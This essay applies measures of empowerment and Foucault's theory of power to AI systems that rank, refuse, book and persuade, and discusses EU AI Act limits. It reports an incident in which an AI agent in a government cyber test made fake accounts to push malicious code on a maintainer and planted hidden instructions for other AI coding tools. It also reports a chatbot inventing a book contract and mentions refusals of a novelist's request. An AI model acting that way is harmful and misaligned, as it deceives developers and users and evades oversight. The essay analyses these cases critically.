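Suppose a woman can watch any of four films and reliably gets whichever she chooses, so her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. A ranking system then promotes one film, picked at random. She watches the promoted film 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. She could still get any of the four if she chose it, so her empowerment is still 2 bits.

The same mathematics can measure the system's influence on her choice. Someone who does not know which film the system promoted considers all four equally likely, because the system picks at random. That person's uncertainty is 2 bits. Learning which film the system promoted reduces it to

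−(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.36 + 1.00 = 1.36 bits.

The system's influence is the difference, about 0.64 bits. If the system instead locks every film except the one it picks, her actions no longer affect what she can watch, so her empowerment falls to 0. The system's influence rises to the full 2 bits.

A figure of 70% is high for ranking alone. In the shopping experiment, placement in the chat produced 26.8%, while argument produced 61.2%. If each reader had made a single choice among five books, one of them sponsored at random, placement would correspond to about 0.02 bits of influence and argument to about 0.58. The amount of influence also depends on the number of options. The players in the game with two squares also picked the target 70% of the time, but with two options that corresponds to only about 0.12 bits.

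#### Why the count does not change

Empowerment doesn't reflect the ranking system's influence because it takes the maximum over every way the woman could act, including ways she will never act. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call this maximum a device for scoring a situation, not a prediction of behaviour. Empowerment therefore measures capacity and avoids the mistake of equating an ability with its use, but it doesn't change when only her behaviour changes. Even if she chose the promoted option 99% of the time, her empowerment would still be 2 bits, while the system's influence would be about 1.9 bits.

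The two numbers in the example therefore need not add up to 2, because her score depends on everything she could do, while the system's score is calculated with her actual habits held fixed. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the measure for a single agent does not extend directly to several agents who interact. In a case like this, a researcher has to decide whose behaviour to hold fixed.

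Empowerment also doesn't measure what a person would lose by choosing an option. A man with a gun to his head can hand over his wallet or refuse. The two outcomes are easy to tell apart, so he has 1 bit of empowerment, the same as someone choosing between tea and coffee.

#### Why force scores highest

Measuring influence does detect steering, but it gives the lock a higher score (2 bits) than the ranking system (0.64 bits). A robot that carried the woman, asleep, into one of four rooms at random would also score 2 bits. Dahl's measure, M, is higher for the lock too. Without any intervention, she has a 25% chance of watching a given film. Promoting that film raises the chance to 70%, so M is 0.45. Locking the others raises it to 100%, so M is 0.75.

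Foucault would reject this order, because he held that power works only on people who could act otherwise. The ranking system therefore exercises power over her choice of film. The lock, or the robot, physically determines which film or room she ends up with, though she may still refuse to watch the one film left. A scale that measures only influence thus gives its highest score to a case he did not count as a relationship of power.

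One remedy is to use the two numbers together, and to count influence on an outcome as power in Foucault's sense only if the person's own empowerment over that outcome is above zero. This separates the ranking system from the lock, but it does not measure how bad either one is, and it still leaves out what the person would lose by refusing.

### Measures of what people can achieve

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a different approach, which measures an agent's power by how well it could achieve randomly drawn goals, on average, if it acted optimally for each one. A situation therefore gives an agent more power if it is a good starting point for many different goals. They used this measure to study whether AI agents that pursue their goals optimally would tend to gather power.

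In the example, suppose that each film has a random value to the woman between 0 and 1. The best of four such films is worth 0.8 on average, and a single film is worth 0.5, so this measure detects the lock. It does not detect the ranking system, because it assumes that she always finds the best film. Averaging over goals captures more about what options are worth than counting them does, but neither method detects steering.

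Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham dropped the assumption that people act as well as possible. For each goal a person might have, they take the probability that she would achieve it, given a realistic model of how she behaves. They call this her capability for that goal. In the simplest case, where time does not matter, her individual power is

log₂ (C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + … + C_N^ζ),

where each *C* is the capability for one goal and ζ is a number above 1, which gives reliable success more weight than a mere chance of it.

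To apply this, we need to know what the woman wants as well as what she watches. Suppose her favourite is equally likely to be any of the four films. She takes whatever the system promotes 60% of the time, and otherwise picks her favourite, so she watches the promoted film 70% of the time, as before. If the system promotes a comedy, she is certain to get it if it is her favourite, but has only a 40% chance of getting her favourite if it is one of the other three. With ζ = 2, her individual power is log₂ (1 + 3 × 0.16), or about 0.57 bits, down from 2.

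| Measure | No intervention | One film promoted | Other three locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her empowerment | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| The system's influence | 0 bits | 0.64 bits | 2 bits |
| Average achievable value | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Her individual power, with ζ = 2 | 2 bits | 0.57 bits | 0 bits |

Individual power is the only measure that falls when the system steers her and falls further when it locks the films. But this result depends on the assumption about her favourites. If she had no preference in those 60% of cases and was glad of a suggestion, she would still watch the promoted film 70% of the time, and the system would not have kept her from anything she wanted. Viewing records would look the same in both cases, so a researcher would have to ask people for their preferences first, as Sabour and colleagues did.

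Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the other measures can badly mislead someone designing an assistant to increase people's power. Suppose one phone offers a thousand wallpapers but can't make calls, and another has a single wallpaper but can call any of four friends. The first phone gives its owner about 10 bits of empowerment and the second gives 2, although the owner may only want to talk to a friend. In simulations of random situations, the measures tended to rise and fall together, but they gave the same situation the highest score only about half the time.

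People can also lack individual power even when outcomes reveal their goals. A drinks machine might have four buttons, each wired to deliver the drink meant for the next button along. An observer who knows the wiring can tell from the can what the customer wanted, and the customer's empowerment is the full 2 bits. But customers who trust the labels never get the drink they want, so their individual power collapses. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that individual power is a safe target for an AI system. In further work, they examine how an assistant could improve its score by choosing which goals to count.

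Individual power can also miss persuasion. The measure adds up a person's chances of achieving every goal on the list, regardless of which goal she has or how she came to have it. Suppose an assistant talks a reader who came for a thriller into wanting a sponsored romance. If she could have got either book before the conversation and could still get either afterwards, her score is the same.

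## Whether Foucault's account fits AI that shapes choices

Suppose an online bookshop's AI assistant talks a reader out of a thriller and into a sponsored romance. By Foucault's definition, this is an exercise of power only if someone acts, the action acts on the reader's actions rather than her body, and she could still do otherwise. All three conditions would obviously hold for a human bookseller, but each needs checking for an AI system.

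### Who acts

#### A company using a tool

Since Foucault held that only persons exercise power, he would presumably say that the people running the bookshop exercise it and the assistant is their instrument. That is usually the right description, because someone at the shop decided to promote certain titles and could decide to stop.

The philosopher Seth Lazar accepts this for systems that merely apply rules their owners wrote. But in *Automatic Authorities* (2024), he argues that a system very likely has power itself if it can substantially affect someone, could have done otherwise, and is not under anyone else's effective control. It need not be conscious or morally responsible. Lazar thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude qualify.

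Lazar's *Lecture I* (2024) bases this partly on how developers train chatbots. One copy of a model writes pairs of answers, another copy ranks them against a list of principles, and the developers use the rankings for further training. The first such list for Claude drew on sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Its principles overlapped and had no order of priority, so the model did most of the interpreting. Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot how a character might poison her husband. The company wrote a principle about avoiding harm, but the model decides whether this scene violates it. Lazar concludes that both the company and the model exercise power over the user.

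An owner can still be responsible for a system that is out of their control. A farmer who keeps a bull in a field with a public footpath changes where people walk. He doesn't control the bull from minute to minute, and it could do otherwise, so by Lazar's test it may have power over walkers. Walkers need to know about the bull when they plan a route, but the farmer is still responsible for keeping it there, so they need to know about him if they want to complain.

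#### AI as an actor in its own right

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that some AI systems are now actors in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. They count a system as an actor if others have to arrange their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily get around it. One example is a fraud-detection system that leads a bank to freeze an account. They exclude markets because prices emerge from many people's dealings rather than from one bounded system. They compare AI systems to companies, which courts came to treat as actors for practical reasons, without believing that companies had souls.

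They cite Foucault's 1982 essay for the idea that AI systems can structure what people are able to do. His account of power's effect supports them, but he attributed power to persons. Their test also seems too easy to pass, because a traffic light would pass it. Drivers plan around the light, treat red as an order and cannot override it, yet few people would call it an actor.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues list further qualities, such as being partly opaque even to designers and being hard to remove from an institution. A traffic light lacks these qualities, but they mostly describe why a system is difficult to control, and a system can be difficult to control and still be a tool. In the frozen account case, the bank chose the system and can unfreeze the money. A customer who regards the system as the actor may forget to complain to the bank.

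#### An agent that nobody told to deceive

An incident from July 2026 is harder to trace to a person. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI agents could solve a hacking challenge. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. In its *Incident Report*, AISI (2026) writes that the agent created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, that nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone, and that a human maintainer refused. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, quotes the agent telling a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair".

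This was an attempt to act on someone's actions, because the code could be added only if a maintainer approved it. The testers had set the task, allowed internet access and switched off safety filters, so they were responsible for much of what made the attempt possible. But none of them was trying to influence the maintainer. It would be strange to conclude that nobody was trying to exercise power in a campaign that used fake accounts, but that conclusion follows if only persons can exercise power.

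The model's aims are less clear. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Its stated reasoning is therefore a poor guide to its aims. Its behaviour was easier to interpret, since it kept working towards the maintainer's approval.

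Foucault's definition of power as action upon action fits this case if we drop his remark about persons. But the case doesn't show that agents often behave this way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and AISI cautions that the conditions were unusual.

#### Aims without an author

Some effects of AI have no single agent behind them, human or artificial. Lazar points out that when people blame "the algorithm" for misleading users, a person or a bot has usually written the misleading posts. A recommender system may promote such posts, other users may copy them, and after some years public debate may be angrier than anyone planned. This resembles the power relations Foucault called "intentional and nonsubjective".

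However, Lazar also sees a difference from older structures such as language, which no one can change at will. Mark Zuckerberg could decide that Facebook's feed should spread fewer polarising posts. Even if no one planned the angry debate, the owner of the ranking rule is answerable for leaving that rule unchanged, just as the councillors were answerable for keeping the ban on flats they inherited.

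### Whether the system acts on what people do

AI systems differ greatly in how much they need from the people they affect. The table follows one woman through four of them.

| What the system does | What happens whatever she decides | What still depends on her |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks job advertisements | Some jobs appear first | Which jobs she applies for |
| Refuses her a loan | This bank does not lend to her | Whether she appeals or tries another bank |
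| Disables her car after a missed payment | The car won't start | Whether she pays |
| Books a hotel for her | She has a booking | Whether she keeps it, and whether she delegates again |

The ranked list is a clear case of power in Foucault's sense, because it achieves nothing unless she applies for something.

#### Refusals

The bank's system can refuse her a loan while she is asleep. This isn't violence by Foucault's test, since nobody touches her or her belongings. The bank has removed an option, as the librarian does by locking the library. The refusal affects her conduct mainly before and after it happens. If she knows that the system marks down people who change jobs often, she may stay in a job she dislikes to get a mortgage. If the bank keeps its criteria secret, they can't guide her this way, but she still doesn't get the loan.

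Lazar defines power more broadly, to include making someone's life go better or worse, so refusing a loan is an exercise of power whether or not it changes what the applicant does. Lazar also counts breaking a man's arm as an exercise of power, while Foucault would call it violence. The broader definition may fit the woman's case better, because she is complaining about not having a loan rather than about being steered.

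One of Lazar's examples is a lender that disables a borrower's car after a missed payment. Debt collection used to be unreliable, so borrowers could sometimes miss a payment and get away with it. Suppose a lender used to repossess one car in ten when borrowers missed a payment, and now switches off every one. Missing a payment is much riskier because the penalty is ten times as likely, even though it is no harsher. Switching off the car acts on a thing, which is violence by Foucault's test, but the lender does it to get the borrower to pay. The guard who locks a man in until he signs a confession combines force and power in the same way.

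Other systems make an act impossible instead of punishing it. Meta put a four-foot boundary around each user's avatar in its virtual world, Horizons, to stop others from groping it. Users could have broken a rule against groping. Lazar contrasts laws with platforms that partly make up the relationships people have through them, where people can refuse only if the designers have made refusal possible. Foucault's condition therefore fails for this one act, because users who can't grope anyone are not obeying. They can still insult each other or leave. The boundary also gives the people it protects more options, because they can move around without being groped.

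#### Delegated decisions

An AI assistant that books a hotel does something the user would otherwise do herself. If a woman asks for a room near the station for under £100 and the assistant finds one, she is using it as a tool, much as she might use a travel agent.

Suppose, though, that the company behind the assistant takes a commission from a hotel chain. If the assistant only listed hotels, the chain would need her to click on one of its own. When the assistant books the room for her, she doesn't get to decide for or against the chain's hotel first. She can refuse only by not delegating the booking or by cancelling it afterwards. If the booking is non-refundable and the assistant did not ask her to confirm it, cancelling costs her the price of the room.

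She didn't choose a hotel, so it would be misleading to say that the company steered her choice. Foucault's definition still applies to what she does about delegating and cancelling. For such a system, a researcher should look at when it requires confirmation, what it discloses, and how hard or expensive it is to undo what it has done. The order in which it evaluated hotels also matters, but that order affects her whether or not she thinks about it.

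Besides making fake accounts, the agent in the AISI incident tried to plant hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools, a more extreme way of avoiding people's decisions. If a tool had followed them, its owner would have had no chance to refuse. By Foucault's test, this acts on a thing, the tool, though it could greatly affect the person who relies on it.

### Whether people can still refuse

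Refusing an option is different from refusing to be steered toward it. Lazar describes companies that choose the wording of online advertisements by testing versions on large populations without telling people they are test subjects. A person who sees the version that works best on people like her can decline the product, but she cannot object to the method if she doesn't know about it.

Foucault's condition for power requires only that a person can decline the AI product, so hidden, personalized steering usually meets it. But people who don't know that someone is steering them have no reason to look for ways around it, so the designers face less resistance than a head teacher who bans phones.

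Looking at one person at a time can also hide how much power a system has. Lazar imagines an evenly divided electorate in which someone can shift each voter very slightly. Suppose each side has five million voters, and a feed persuades one in 500 on one side to switch. That moves 10,000 votes and creates a majority of 20,000. The feed has determined the result, even though nearly everyone votes as they would have anyway and those who switched could have refused.

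#### Choices that only look like choices

In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that people can have plenty of options while losing the ability to choose among them. Ji takes the word "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for big decisions that change the person who makes them, are often irreversible, and leave another possible life unlived. She distinguished opting from converting, in which someone is pushed into new values, and from drifting, in which someone takes small steps without noticing where they lead. Ji worries that AI advice can make converting or drifting look like opting.

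One of Ji's cases is a security guard in Guangdong, China, who worked twelve-hour shifts and wrote poems. Over several months, a chatbot praised his work, claimed to be negotiating a contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and told him where to meet an agent. The chatbot had made up the contract and the meeting. Ji's more ordinary case is a student who chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, but AI is also changing the entry-level jobs the degree leads to.

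The guard's case is serious, but we can describe it as deception without a new concept. The student's case fits Ji's theory better, but it is harder to blame on AI advice because a careers adviser could have recommended the same degree. Ji accepts that teachers, families and markets always shape what people hope for, but sees a special danger in AI because it can turn a vague interest into a confident plan before the person has had time to try it, be disappointed and reconsider.

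That is plausible, but Ji's argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how often it happens. A researcher could compare students who used a chatbot to plan their studies with similar students who didn't. A year later, the researcher could ask both groups what alternatives they had considered and whether they had changed their plans.

Ji is most convincing about how unequally such advice affects people. A student with savings and relatives in the profession can treat a chatbot's plan as one opinion and can recover if it fails. Another student may have nobody else to ask and no money for a second degree. Both are free subjects in Foucault's sense, but a mistake would harm the second student far more. Ji therefore wants institutions to record the assumptions behind a system's recommendation and to offer people a second chance when the recommended path goes wrong.

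#### People who notice, leave or play along

A defender of Foucault could reply that people do resist such systems. The guard in Guangdong printed more than five hundred pages of chat records and took a train to the company's office to demand an explanation. The software maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who distrusted it opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. Lazar writes that the social effects of platforms reflect "bottom-up resistance and appropriation" as well as influence from above.

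These people noticed something, but the guard took months, and AISI writes that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. Warnings are not always enough either, since more than half of the readers who received one in the shopping experiment still chose a sponsored book.

Someone bored with a streaming service can easily leave it, but leaving is much harder for a trader whose customers all use one marketplace. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues observe that organizations also come to depend on AI systems as procedures are redesigned around them and staff learn to work with them. An employee may then be able to avoid the system only by changing jobs.

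People can also learn what a system rewards and adapt to it. Suppose a job applicant discovers that a screening program rejects anyone with a gap in their work history. She describes the year she spent caring for her father as "self-employment" and gets an interview. This is one of the "possible inventions" that Foucault expected, but the rule remains in place for the next applicant, and the employer may tighten it. Ji makes a related criticism of explanations that tell people how to reverse an automated decision. They help people meet a standard the system has already set, but don't address whether that standard is worth meeting.

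So people can resist, but a few examples don't show how often they do or whether it changes anything. For a given system, it would help to know how many people change their settings, contest a result or leave, what they lose by doing so, and whether the operator then alters the system.

### Where EU law draws the line

Lawmakers can't ban every system that affects what people choose, and the European Union's AI Act bans only a small part of this influence. Article 5 prohibits supplying or using an AI system that deploys subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques, but only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

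The comparison with what people would otherwise have decided is close to Dahl's definition of power, but Dahl did not ask whether the person exercising power had impaired the other person's judgment or harmed them.

Much ordinary influence remains legal. Under *Recital 29*, common and lawful commercial practices, such as advertising, do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a system is likely to count as "lawful persuasion" if it operates transparently, facilitates free and informed consent, and complies with the relevant law, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* gives the example of personalised recommendations based on transparent algorithms. Whether harm is significant under the guidelines depends on its severity,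 scale, cumulative effects and reversibility, and on how vulnerable the affected people are.

*EU AI Act prohibited practices* points out that a feed designed to hold people's attention does not automatically break the rule. The assistant that hid its aim of selling sponsored books comes closer to breaking it, because it deceived readers and changed what many of them chose. But a disappointing book costs only a few dollars, so a regulator would have to rely on scale or cumulative effects. The regulator would have a much easier case against an assistant that secretly pushed people towards ruinous loans.

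If the guard in Guangdong had lived in the EU, a regulator would have had to decide whether the word "purposefully" covers a false promise that nobody at the company planned. The question of who acts therefore also matters in law.

Radel-Cormann's *Prohibited AI practices* (2025) notes that the prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025 and that the guidelines the Commission adopted two days later are non-binding. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), a further ban took effect on 2 December 2026, covering AI-generated sexual images of people who have not consented and child sexual abuse material. *Chapter II* lists ten prohibitions in total, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

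Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, doubts that law can control this kind of power. Veitch compares AI to what Foucault called governmentality, which worked by "disposing things" instead of imposing laws on people. Veitch considers it a category mistake to apply legal norms to AI systems' decisions, because the systems are not legal persons and sanctions do not deter them. Article 5 largely avoids this problem, because it binds the companies that provide or use a system. Veitch is more persuasive about enforcement. He cites the European Commission adviser Paul Nemitz, who notes that large companies move easily across borders while the agencies that police them are often small and underfunded.

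### Power without manipulation

Even if regulators enforced Article 5 perfectly, companies could still exercise a great deal of power. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some health authorities hoped to use phone apps to find people who had been near an infected person. Lazar explains that these apps could work properly on iPhones and Android phones only through a Bluetooth system developed by Apple and Google. To protect privacy, the companies chose a decentralised design, which could not support the work of human contact tracers. They may have been right about privacy, but Lazar argues that the decision belonged to public health authorities.

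Foucault's account explains this case well. Two companies changed what governments and patients could do without forcing, deceiving or commanding anyone. A researcher would have found no manipulation, but asking how the companies had structured other people's options would have led them to examine the Bluetooth design.

The account is less helpful for judging what the companies did. Lazar complains, much as Fraser did, that Foucault said little about why dominating power was bad or what to do about it. Foucault's later aim of keeping domination to a minimum only partly answers this, because a health ministry that can't build the app it wants still has many other ways to act. Lazar proposes asking whether people use power for justified ends, whether they follow proper procedures, and whether they have the authority to use it at all. Apple and Google used their power for reasonably justified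 ends, but they had little authority to use it.

The same questions apply to a chatbot that refuses requests. Lazar points out that these refusals, which developers usually describe as making the model safe, also govern the people who use it. Few would object if it refused to explain how to build a bomb, but the novelist with the poisoning scene has better grounds for complaint. She can try another chatbot or buy a book on toxicology, so she is far from dominated, but she had no say in the rule and may have nobody to appeal to when the model misapplies it.
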